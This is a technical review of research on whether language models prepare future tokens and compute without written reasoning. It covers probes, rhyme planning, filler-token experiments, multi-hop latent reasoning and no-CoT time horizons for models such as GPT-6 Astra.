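To test whether storage and prediction compete for capacity, Monea and colleagues added a second position after every input token. The model reads the token at the first, the input position, and predicts the next token at the second, the prediction position. Later positions can always read input positions, but can read a prediction position only while it is among the most recent 64. The model therefore stores long-term information at input positions, and prediction positions specialise in predicting the next token. The extra positions add no layers, so the longest chain of dependent steps stays the same.

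The design improved the loss at all five model sizes Monea and colleagues tried, from 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters, and the advantage grew from 0.042 to 0.068. But it also gives the model an extra step of computation before each prediction. To isolate this effect, they built a control called Delayed State, with the same two positions per token and the same amount of computation. In the control, later positions permanently read the prediction positions, so those positions have to both predict the next token and supply information to later positions.

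| Parameters | Loss, standard | Loss, Delayed State | Loss, separated | Gain from the extra step | Further gain from separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.810 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 | 0.037 | 0.020 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.491 | 2.470 | 0.046 | 0.021 |
| 1.68 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 | 0.048 | 0.020 |

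As the last two columns show, all the growth in the total advantage comes from the extra step. The gain from separation is about 0.02 at every size, so its share of the advantage falls from half at the smallest size to less than a third at the largest.

A second control kept all the prediction positions in memory permanently, which gave later positions twice as much to read. It also did worse than the separated model at every size, so the separated model's advantage doesn't come from more memory.

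Monea and colleagues also tested how much the models depend on what they store by letting trained models read only the most recent 64 stored positions. The loss rose 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in the separated models as in the Delayed State models, which suggests that the separated models had stored more information useful to distant positions.

These results support the view that storage and prediction compete. The effect of this competition appears small, close to the local myopia bonus of 0.02 that Wu and colleagues found with a different method. The match may be a coincidence, since the models and texts differ and the bonus measures only the harm to the current prediction. The competition also doesn't seem to fade in larger models, even though their extra capacity might have made room for both jobs. This may be because larger models also store more useful information.

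Most of the comparisons rest on one training run per model. Monea and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds only for the 131-million-parameter model, and the differences held up. A loss difference of 0.02 can still matter, since a standard model needs a lot of additional text to close a small gap. The largest standard model needed 2.6 times as many tokens to match the separated one, although that figure includes the benefit of the extra step.

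### Reading future tokens from one hidden state

Losses show how much preparation helps but not what a model prepares. Future Lens (Pal et al., 2023), an early method for looking for specific future tokens, tests whether a single hidden state contains information about tokens after the next one. In one version, a trained linear map estimates the final hidden state at the following position from the hidden state at the current one. Decoding this estimate predicts the token two places ahead.

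Such forecasts worked better than chance, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the model plans. After "New", the features that favour "York" may also favour "City" one token later. These features would be breadcrumbs, because they help with the present prediction. The model could also compute "City" at the position of "York" without retrieving anything from earlier positions.

Rofin and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead and checked which features the maps relied on. Features that mainly affect later predictions contributed less than features that mainly affect the next one. They consider this strong evidence that most look-ahead in ordinary text comes from breadcrumbs. This result describes the average, though, and a few specialised features could still carry plans that would do little to improve a general map's predictions.

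The look-ahead is also short. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on text that three large open-weight models had generated from general prompts. The probes' accuracy fell steadily with distance, and eight tokens ahead they did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a hidden state, but later positions may never use it. Ma and Rui point out that a position can collect information just by attending to an earlier word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, although the task needs no planning. The probe may also do some of the computation itself. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, warn that probe results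 depend on how powerful the probe is and how much data it gets.

To show that a model uses a stored result, researchers have to change the result and observe a change in the output.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The first, forward planning, requires that a representation of a future word cause the model to produce that word at least two tokens later. The second, backward planning, requires that the same representation also cause the model to produce earlier words that lead up to the future word.

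For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin". If removing this representation stops it from saying "Austin" later, that is forward planning. But the model can predict the next word, "is", without knowing the capital, so the example involves no backward planning.

To choose between "a" and "an", a model has to anticipate the next word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", for example, it has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an". Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them did well when the answer was "a", the more common article. When it was "an", the two smallest models always got it wrong, the middle ones improved with size, and only the largest was right more than 80 percent of the time.

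The researchers then split the models' internal activity into features using transcoders, which are networks similar to sparse autoencoders that imitate a model's feed-forward layers. They found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", active just before the article. Removing these features made the models less likely to choose "an" correctly, and making them five times as strong when a model had failed greatly improved its answers.

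Much of this effect passed through other features that favour "a" or "an". When the researchers held those features fixed, changing the planning features had a much weaker effect. This counts against the simpler explanation that "accountant" and "an" happen to have similar vectors.

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using Future Lens on three models with one to three billion parameters. In the late layers at the position that predicts the article, the method's top five predictions for the following word included the right one about 90 percent of the time. Kim and Lee also found a direction in the models' token embeddings that separates words starting with a vowel sound from words starting with a consonant sound. This direction correctly classified nearly all words whose spelling suggests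 the wrong article, such as "hour" and "university".

Kim and Lee mapped this direction back to the position where the model predicts the article and shifted the hidden state along it. At the best layers, this flipped 84 to 90 percent of the articles, so the models do use the forecast.

Kim and Lee's small models seem to do better than Hanna and Ameisen's, but the tasks differ. Kim and Lee kept only cases in which the model had predicted both the article and the next word correctly. Hanna and Ameisen's models first had to work out a word from its description.

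Both studies favour the breadcrumbs hypothesis. Anticipating "accountant" improves the current prediction, so the loss at that position is enough to train the model to do it. It is less certain whether the next position uses the stored forecast. The forecast Kim and Lee found is clearest in late layers, and a later position can read a result only in layers above the one that produced it. The position that predicts "accountant" would therefore have few layers left to use the forecast, and it may work out the word again from the description.

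### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming requires a model to look further ahead. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. Hanna and Ameisen describe an example in which the model follows the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they changed the planned word there, both the ending and the words leading up to it changed. The result meets both conditions for planning. It also indicates that the model stores the plan at the line break and that later positions use it, because the intervention was several tokens before the rhyme.

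Ma and Rui looked for the same behaviour in open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes to predict the second rhyme word, which usually came about eight tokens after the line break. In larger models, probes at the line break did much better than probes at the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3, the difference rose from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

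They then tested whether the models use this information. They ran a model on two couplets with different rhymes, copied one hidden state from the second run into the first, and checked which rhyme the model produced:

- In Gemma-3-27B, copying the hidden state of the first line's last word changed the rhyme in the early layers but had little effect after about layer 30. From there on, copying the hidden state at the line break worked instead, and at layer 33 it produced the other rhyme 63 percent of the time.
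- In all the other models, including the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, copying the hidden state at the line break had almost no effect. Copying the one at the rhyme word worked at every layer.

Gemma-3-27B therefore moves the rhyme to the line break and later reads it from there. The other models instead compute the ending when they produce it, by looking back at the original rhyme word. Probes also found the rhyme at the line break in these models, but the models did not use it to produce the ending.

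Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma-3-27B mainly to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. At the line break, three of them put at least 95 percent of their attention on the rhyme word. Copying what the five heads passed on from that word in a prompt with a different rhyme made the model produce that rhyme 57 percent of the time, about 90 percent of the effect of copying the whole hidden state. The rhyme reaches the line break around layer 30 of 62, so later positions can use it from there only in roughly the upper half of the network.

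The 63 percent figure comes from only five pairs of couplets with 20 samples each, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 48 to 78 percent. The experiment shows that the model stores which sound to rhyme with, but it doesn't establish whether the model also stores which word it will use. If the first line ends in "fright", the model may store at the line break only that the next line should rhyme with "fright", rather than the specific word "night".

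Other tests on open-weight models also found little planning at the line break. According to Ma and Rui's summary, *What's the plan?* (2026) steered models towards another rhyme by adding a vector to the hidden state. In most models with up to 30 billion parameters, this worked at the last word of the first line rather than at the line break.

*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), again using open-weight models, strengthened features for a different rhyme word at the line break and let the models write the whole next line. This changed the first word of the line but did not affect the rhyme six words later. Only steering within the new line, close to the rhyme, affected it. The result doesn't rule out what Ma and Rui found in Gemma-3-27B, because replacing a whole hidden state is a much bigger change than strengthening one feature. But it suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku's behaviour is not typical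 of open-weight models.

The Qwen-3 models that Hanna and Ameisen studied lie somewhere in between. The larger ones rhymed correctly more than half the time and often identified a rhyme before they reached it, but even they rarely adjusted the words leading up to it. When the researchers steered the models towards a chosen word in ordinary prose, both kinds of planning appeared and increased with model size, though forward planning developed faster. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similarly strict standard, counting a feature as a plan only if it encodes a future token and influences the tokens before it.

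A plan that meets this strict standard could still be a breadcrumb, so it is not necessarily better evidence for pre-caching. In a well-written couplet, the words of the second line lead up to the rhyme. A model that predicts "rabbit" in advance can therefore better predict the earlier words "hunger" and "starving", and the loss at those words can train it to plan.

Pre-caching is a more natural explanation when a model stores a rhyme that affects only the end of the line and not the words in between. Circuit sharing could also produce this, since the model needs to find rhymes at other positions anyway. Interventions on a trained model can't separate these causes, because they show what a stored result does but not which losses led the model to store it.

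### How far ahead, and along how many paths

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied how the task affects how far ahead a model plans. They trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3 and used another network to compress groups of hidden states into short codes. Then they measured the mutual information between the code for a prompt and the code for the model's final hidden state at each later position. Mutual information is zero when the two codes are statistically independent.

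On sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell quickly, to about a fifth of its initial value ten tokens into the continuation. It stayed high on a path-finding task, in which the prompt lists the connections in a network in random order and the model has to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. For paths with two intermediate points, the prompt's hidden states contained more information about the second point than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

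It would be sensible for the model to find the rest of the path once it has written the start, because this helps with the very next token. Suppose the start is connected to points 5 and 9, and only the route through 5 reaches the goal. The model can't choose 5 reliably until it knows how the path continues.

Within the prompt, however, knowing the path doesn't help the model predict the next token, because the connections are in random order and the first token of every answer is the fixed starting point. If the model already computes part of the path there, pre-caching or circuit sharing must be responsible. The measurement can't fully establish that the model computes any of the path this early. The list of connections determines the possible paths, so the hidden states could contain information about the answer merely because they record the prompt.

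A second experiment partly addresses this problem. Each network contained two correct paths and one decoy path, with no intermediate points in common. For prompts that the model solved, the researchers compared how much the hidden states revealed about the correct path it didn't write and about the decoy:

| Paths and training | Information about unused correct path, relative to decoy | Share of paths solved |
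|---|---|---|
| Short paths, normal training | 7.6 | 92% |
| Short paths, trained to predict several tokens | 6.3 | 88% |
| Long paths, normal training | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long paths, trained to predict several tokens | 1.8 | 85% |

On short paths, the models held far more information about the unused correct answer than about the decoy, so they had done more than copy the list of connections. On long paths, the difference was much smaller. Training a model to predict several tokens at once helped on long paths but not on short ones. Across tasks, the researchers found no consistent difference between this training and next-token training.

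These numbers are correlations, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use them only for comparisons within a task, not as a direct measure of planning. They did not change the stored information to test whether the path would change. The experiment therefore suggests that a model can hold information about two possible continuations at once, but does not show whether later positions use that information or search the network again.

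## What extra positions add when the model writes down no reasoning

The path-finding experiment couldn't show whether later positions use what a model stores at earlier ones. Filler tokens allow a cleaner test. A researcher asks the model a question, adds tokens that contain no information about the problem, such as a hundred dots, and makes the model answer immediately. Each dot adds a column to the grid of hidden states, along with keys and values that the answer position can attend to. If the model gets more answers right than it does without the dots, the extra columns must have helped in some way.

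After fifty dots, predicting another dot takes hardly any computation. Whatever a filler position computes about the question doesn't help predict the next dot and can only help with the later answer. It therefore can't be a breadcrumb in the usual sense, which is information computed for the current prediction that also happens to help later ones.

### Models that needed training to use dots

The first experiments found no benefit from extra positions. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether written reasoning helps merely because it gives a model more positions to compute with. They replaced the reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with strings of ellipses on eight multiple-choice tests. The longest strings were as long as the longest of 100 chains of thought for the same question. Accuracy didn't rise on any of the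 tests, and it dropped slightly on some. Written reasoning had raised accuracy on seven of the eight, including by 15 percentage points on algebra problems.

This left open whether transformers can't use filler or these models had never learned to. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small four-layer transformer on a problem called 3SUM. The model has to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, when each column of digits is added separately and only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three numbers qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

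Attention compares positions in pairs, which makes it difficult to detect three numbers that sum to zero. With filler dots, the model can assign one pair of numbers to each dot. One layer adds up the pair at the dot's position, and in the next layer the sum is compared with the other numbers to detect a third that brings it to zero. The answer position then combines the results to determine whether any dot has a match. Four numbers form six pairs and twelve form 66, but the model can process all the pairs in the same layers at the same time.

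The model solved every problem when it had dots. Without them, its accuracy fell further behind as the lists grew to twelve numbers, although Pfau and colleagues trained it for five times as many steps. But the model learned to use the dots only when the training data included examples that wrote out half of the method, the sum of every pair, in a fixed order. When each step in the written examples depended on the result of the last one, the model did not learn to use dots. Those steps have to happen one after another, and the model can only process the dots in parallel.

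In a second task, the model had to count the pairs that add up to zero in a list of disguised digits. Only the last token of the list showed how to recover the digits. Earlier positions couldn't do any useful adding, because the causal mask hides later tokens from them. When filler repeated the list after that last token, accuracy reached 94 percent. A long document with a question at the end has the same limitation, since positions in the document can't attend to the question.

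### Gains without special training

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported in 2025 that several newer commercial models benefit from filler that nobody trained them to use, and that repeating the question also improves their answers to maths problems. Repetition may help because the causal mask lets each position in the first copy of the question attend only to the words up to that point, while every position in the second copy can attend to the whole question.

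Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, extended the filler tests to two large open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Each prompt contained five solved examples with filler, then a question, more filler and the word "Answer". The table gives the accuracy without and with filler:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Add a number to a fact** | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
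| **Add two facts** | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| **Find a letter** | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| **Solve equations** | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

Dots, the numbers from 1 upwards and the letters of the alphabet helped about equally. Numbers or letters in scrambled order helped less. Accuracy generally rose with more filler, but levelled off and then fell when the filler was very long.

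Filler placed before the question didn't help at all. This fits the idea that the model uses filler positions to process the question, since only positions after the question can attend to it. It is also evidence against the simpler explanation that any long prompt helps the model answer.

A small net gain can hide larger changes in individual answers. On the two-fact task, adding counting tokens corrected 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers but also made some correct answers wrong. Filler also doesn't help every large model. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on letters, from 43 to 47 percent, but didn't improve on addition.

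Kimi K2.5, a successor trained to reason in writing, also gained from filler when Brauer and colleagues suppressed its reasoning, with accuracy on equations rising from 31 to 46 percent. When it was asked to produce the filler itself, by writing 25 counting tokens and no words, its accuracy on equations rose from 28.7 to 45.8 percent in the attempts where it complied.

### What the filler positions hold

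Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what happens at the dots. This method applies the model's final prediction step to a hidden state from the middle of the network to show the tokens that state makes most likely.

When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them, with ten dots as filler, the first number appeared at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared only in the last layers, right before the answer position. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had retrieved the numbers but failed to add them.

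The dots also changed where the answer position got its information. In layer 40, the answer position put up to 15.8 percent of its attention on the question when there were no dots. With dots, that share fell to 3 or 4 percent, and 13 to 18 percent went to the dots, which attended to the question and to one another.

To test whether the model uses these numbers, Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 on pairs of questions that differed in one fact, such as two people's ages, and copied the keys and values at the dots from one run into the other. With a hundred dots, the copy moved the answer to the question they had copied from up from rank 96 to rank 11 among all possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13 percent of the time.

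For sums of two facts, copying only the twelve positions where the logit lens tended to show the first fact moved the other question's answer up by 65 ranks. Copying the whole filler region moved it up by 70, and copying the remaining 41 positions moved it up by only 12. Different positions therefore hold different parts of the calculation, and the answer depends on those parts.

The researchers also tried to recover the hidden numbers without knowing what to look for. They added up the logit-lens scores across layers and filler positions, after subtracting whatever tokens scored highly in every example. When DeepSeek V3 answered correctly, the top two numbers included the retrieved fact in 85 percent of the one-fact sums and the middle value in 82 percent of the equations. They included both facts in only 35 percent of the two-fact sums, compared with 74 percent for Kimi K2. The intermediate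 results in all of these tasks fit into a single word or number, so the method may work less well on other reasoning.

Filler tokens give the best evidence so far that later positions use results that were not useful at the positions where the model computed them. The reason models do this is less clear. Training may have rewarded them for storing results for later, which would be pre-caching. Circuit sharing is at least as plausible. A model learns to start working on a question when an answer is due, and it may do the same work at a filler dot because it uses the same weights at every position.

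### Filler that does nothing or does harm

A broader study shows how unreliable the benefit is. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 17 types of filler, including lists of animals, Fibonacci numbers and random tokens. They also compared 13 models, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler and ten solved examples in each prompt. The table shows the accuracy of eight of these models without and with filler:

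| Model | Five to seven nested arithmetic operations | Multiplying four-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 61.7% → 91.7% | 65.7% → 72.8% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 23.2% → 26.2% | 33.2% → 30.9% |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
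| **GLM-5** | 11.9% → 13.4% | 42.2% → 39.2% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

The largest gain, for Opus 4.6, is also one of the less certain. Outside users can't insert filler at the start of answers from Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, so the answers Baherwani and colleagues could use may be unrepresentative.

Whether filler helps depends on the task as much as on the model. In tests by Brauer and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 gained 15 points on equations with filler, but on nested arithmetic it scored 23.4 percent without filler and 22.8 percent with it. Claude Opus 4.5 benefited from random tokens on arithmetic but not on multiplication.

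For Qwen3-235B, even the ranking of filler types depended on the prompt. Random numbers and the digits of pi made its multiplication worse with no solved examples in the prompt but better with ten. Every filler type helped it count the variables in a piece of code, but none helped with nested arithmetic. A related model, Qwen3.5-397B, dropped to nearly zero on multiplication when the filler consisted of words such as the names of animals or fruits. This failure had little to do with calculation, because the model had started producing long texts instead of short answers.

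Baherwani and colleagues blocked Qwen3-235B's filler positions from attending to anything before them, and the filler still improved multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples. That improvement clearly didn't come from work on the question at the filler positions. The filler may have helped by changing how the answer position spread its attention, or by moving the answer position later in the text. A higher score with filler is therefore weak evidence of hidden calculation by itself, and the copying experiments on DeepSeek V3 are stronger evidence.

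The study also tried to train Qwen3-235B to benefit from filler. Rewarding correct answers made the model strongly favor certain fillers and improved its arithmetic, but filler gave it no lasting advantage over answering directly. Training it on examples with filler didn't work either. Pfau and colleagues had similar difficulty with a much smaller model.

### More width, the same number of layers

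Filler tokens can't lengthen the chain of dependent steps, because they add positions but no layers. *Filler tokens don’t allow sequential reasoning*, a forum post, compares filler to making each layer larger, and written reasoning to adding layers. The theorems on blank positions are consistent with this, since they show that blanks alone never take a model of fixed depth beyond the class $TC^0$.

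Filler nearly doubled both models' accuracy on equations, which seems to contradict this, because each step in solving them uses the result of the previous one. From ab = 51, the model has to compute 2 × 51 = 102, then 102 − 21 = 81, then 3 × 81 = 243, then 243 − 79 = 164.

A reply to the post resolves the contradiction. A model may be unable to complete a step within three layers at one position, but able to if it divides the work among many positions. This leaves more layers for later steps. Suppose a model has 60 layers and needs 15 for each multiplication, so it can do four in a row. If filler lets it finish each multiplication in 12 layers, it can do five. Filler stops helping once even the most parallel method needs more layers than the model has.

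Four short calculations are far below the limit of a model with about 60 layers, which leaves plenty of room for such savings. The logit lens also showed the equation results in the same order from lower to higher layers with and without filler. The results all appeared at the answer position without filler, but were spread over the dots when the model was given 25 of them. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each result appeared just before the model wrote it down. This is a visual comparison on a single task, but the computation with filler looks like the usual single pass spread over more positions.

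Ordinary words can also give the model extra positions for computation. In the post's example, a prompt lists Paris, Washington and London and then asks which country the second city is in. The model can look up all three countries as it reads the list. If it had to make up the list itself without writing it down, it would have no positions for these lookups and would do much worse, even though the chain of steps would still be short.

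### Two or three facts in a row

Researchers often use multi-hop questions, in which each fact leads to the next, to measure how many dependent steps a model can manage within one pass. "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" has two hops, from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. In a no-CoT test, the model has to answer "Yoko Ono" immediately.

A model may answer correctly only because its pretraining text mentioned the song and Yoko Ono together. To rule this out, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 married couples and a birthplace for one spouse in each. They trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the couples, the training also included questions that combined the two facts. They then tested whether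 the models could combine the facts for the other 243.

All four models had learned the individual facts and could generally combine them in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The order of the layers may explain part of the failure, but not all of it. If a model looks up the spouse in layer 20 and birthplaces in layer 10, the name "Hay" becomes available too late to find the city in the same pass. But facts stored at random layers would be in the right order half of the time. Balesni and colleagues forced Llama to store the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in higher ones, and it still failed. Extra training to represent the spouse in the middle of the network didn't help either.

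The same kinds of model could combine two invented facts when the facts had appeared in the same training document or together in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. Balesni and colleagues therefore warn that models may succeed on real facts because they have memorised the answers, and may fail on invented facts because they learned them in a way too different from pretraining.

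Some chains of lookups fail because the model finds an intermediate result in too late a layer to use it for the next lookup. Brauer and colleagues report that Biran and colleagues (2024) took questions that models had answered wrongly and copied hidden states from late layers into earlier ones, which gave the models a second chance at the next lookup. This corrected up to 66 percent of the wrong answers. Other chains fail because higher layers don't use the intermediate entity even though the model has found it, which happens often according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026).

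Greenblatt tested later models on three-hop questions about real facts. Brauer and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro answered 18 percent of them directly and 34 percent with 300 tokens of counting as filler. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 also did better on multi-hop questions with filler. The warning about memorised answers applies to all questions about real facts, although filler would help little if the model had already memorised the answer.

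### GPT-6 Astra on longer chains

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains than earlier models. It reportedly uses some of its layers more than once per token (Fortune, 2026). For a 2026 online post, Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and gave each one at least 20 times to both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models had to answer with the first token, and OpenAI's software reported no hidden reasoning in any of the 540 answers per model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

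The most informative prompts are four versions of one question. It leads from Albert Einstein's birthplace, Ulm, to the longest river there, the Danube, and on to the last capital city downstream, Belgrade. From there the model has to find the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named, count the letters of the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Each version starts at a different point in the chain:

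| The question starts from | Lookups needed | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. The difference between 70 and 62 percent could easily be chance, but the overall decline is clear. Each row repeats a single question, so the figures measure how reliably the models answer that question, not how they would do on other questions of the same length.

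Subramani calls the study unsystematic. Astra might also sometimes skip a hop, for example by connecting Einstein with the Danube directly, though he thinks this unlikely for most of the questions. He first suspected that Astra scored high on other tests because it had seen the problems in training, but he dropped this idea because he had made up many of his questions himself. Astra never decoded a message in a cipher from one worked example, and it failed on some questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes.

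### Time horizons without written reasoning

A more systematic measure is the no-CoT time horizon. Researchers record how long people need for a range of tasks, test which ones a model can solve without written reasoning, and fit a curve to the results. The horizon is the human working time at which the fitted success rate is 50%. The model itself answers right away, even if its horizon is three minutes.

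*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an online analysis, uses 37 sets of tasks, 31 of which require only a short answer. GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of 3.0 minutes on these tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from less than one minute to about an hour. Astra's horizon is harder to estimate because it scored at least 98 percent on ten of the 37 sets. When a model solves nearly everything, the curve of success rate against task length is almost flat, and it crosses 50 percent far beyond the tasks that people have timed.

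The result therefore depends on how the analysts deal with the missing difficult tasks:

| Treatment of the short-answer tests | Estimated horizon for Astra |
|---|---|
| All tests as they are | 2.5 hours |
| Leave out tests that Astra has nearly mastered | 9.2 minutes |
| Add ten imaginary tests lasting 2 to 96 hours, with a score of zero | 18.7 minutes |
| Add three imaginary tests lasting 4, 8 and 16 hours, with a score of zero | 43 minutes |

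The team guesses 15 to 40 minutes, though it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute arrived at 30 minutes using only maths problems. The same team had used data up to April 2026 to predict a horizon of slightly over 7 minutes by 2028.

A commenter objected that the imaginary tests have no basis in the data. The team replied that Astra already fails many much shorter puzzles, so it would be very unlikely to solve tasks that take people days. That is reasonable, but the estimate still depends partly on results nobody has measured. It also depends on the choice of a 50 percent success rate. At 80 percent, Astra's horizon on the short-answer tests is only between one and one and a half minutes, with or without the ten imaginary tests.

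The team also calculated a separate horizon for each set of tasks where this made sense. These horizons ranged from 15 seconds for a type of number puzzle to 2.6 hours for a monitoring task, and were typically two to three minutes. But these figures leave out the tests that Astra has nearly mastered, including some of those where it improved most.

The raw scores are easier to interpret. On following chains of up to ten lookups, GPT-5.5 scored 63 percent and Astra scored 100 percent. Astra also scored higher on causal reasoning (100 percent, up from GPT-5.5's 44) and on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual patterns (55 percent, up from 1). On Sudoku, Astra scored only 31 percent, compared with 25 percent for GPT-5.5.

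Even these scores don't measure the number of dependent steps. When a prompt lists all the links, doubling can follow sixteen hops in six layers, so a perfect score on ten lookups doesn't require ten steps in a row. The time a person needs is an even rougher guide. A task may take a person half an hour because there are many possibilities to check, and a transformer can check many at once. This would also explain why Astra can solve long maths problems but fail a six-hop question that takes a person two minutes.

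Extra positions still help Astra on competition maths, where 500 counting tokens raised its accuracy from 77.1 to 89.5 percent, though 1,000 tokens brought no further gain. On a strategy task with numerical answers, as few as ten filler tokens lowered its accuracy by 14 points.

### Calculating while reading

In the question about Einstein, the starting point comes last. The model reads "element", "atomic number" and "airport" before it has anything to look up, so it has to do the whole chain of lookups in the positions at the end. If a text instead presents its steps in the order they need solving, the model has a chance to work on each one as it reads.

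LatentMathBench tests this case with randomly generated calculations. A prompt may set a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3, and then list up to dozens of changes:

1. b = b − d
2. d = a + 1
3. b = b − c
4. c = d − b

A short comment after each line prompts the model to think of the new value without stating it. The comment serves as filler in the right place. At the end, the model has to give the final value of one variable without writing anything else. Here, b becomes 6 and then 4, d becomes 9, and c ends up as 5.

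The longest chain of dependent steps in these four lines has three steps. Line 2 needs only the starting value of a, so the model can compute it at the same time as line 1.

The benchmark's developer measured how many lines each model could handle with 50 percent success. Astra managed about four times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as many as GPT-4. But OpenAI says the computation in Astra is at most about twice as deep as in GPT-4.

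Part of Astra's lead came from shortcuts. On some long but simple calculations with a single variable, it could predict the final value from statistical regularities without doing all the steps. For example, division tends to produce small numbers, so a small number is a good guess whatever happened earlier. The developer therefore added two versions where such guesses don't help. One uses only swaps between variables. The other uses addition, subtraction and bitwise XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ.

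All the models did worse on the new versions, but Astra still handled about three times as many steps as the others. Swaps can still be solved with the doubling method, as with the five cups. The developer considers the version with XOR and a single variable the best test of step-by-step calculation, because each line changes the result of the line before and little can be done in parallel.

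## Designs in which the chain of steps grows with the length of the text

A calculation in which each line changes the previous line's result would be much easier for a model if later positions could build on the finished results of earlier ones. In a standard transformer, later positions can use a result from one layer only in the layers above it. Several newer designs add connections that, in the grid of four tokens and three layers, would be arrows running sideways along a row or from a high row down to a lower row at the next position.

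The table gives the longest chain for each design. It counts layers and sideways steps, and leaves out routes through sampled tokens.

| Design | New arrows into position 4 | Longest chain in the small grid | With $L$ layers and $T$ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard transformer** | None | 3 | $L$ |
| **Recurrent layers** | From $h_3^{(l)}$ to $h_4^{(l)}$ in each row | 6 | $L+T-1$ |
| **Middle layer $s$ feeds the next position** | From $h_3^{(2)}$ to layer 1 | 9 | $(T-1)s+L$ |
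| **Top layer feeds the next position** | From $h_3^{(3)}$ to layer 1 | 12 | $TL$ |
| **Keys and values come from the top layer** | From $h_1^{(3)}$, $h_2^{(3)}$ and $h_3^{(3)}$ to every layer | 12 | $TL$ |
| **All layers run twice** | None | 6 | $2L$ |

A downward arrow adds far more steps than a sideways one, because the chain can climb through the layers again at every position.

The added connections between positions make pretraining harder, because the computer can no longer compute a layer at every position at once. It has to finish position 1,999 before it can start position 2,000. Designers therefore either choose an update between positions that can be computed without running every step in order, or train the model using an approximation of the full chain.

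### Sideways steps that collapse into a few rounds

Mamba, a design from 2023, replaces attention with a running memory that each layer updates from token to token. For a single number $s$ in this memory, the update at position $t$ is

$$s_t = a_t\,s_{t-1} + b_t$$

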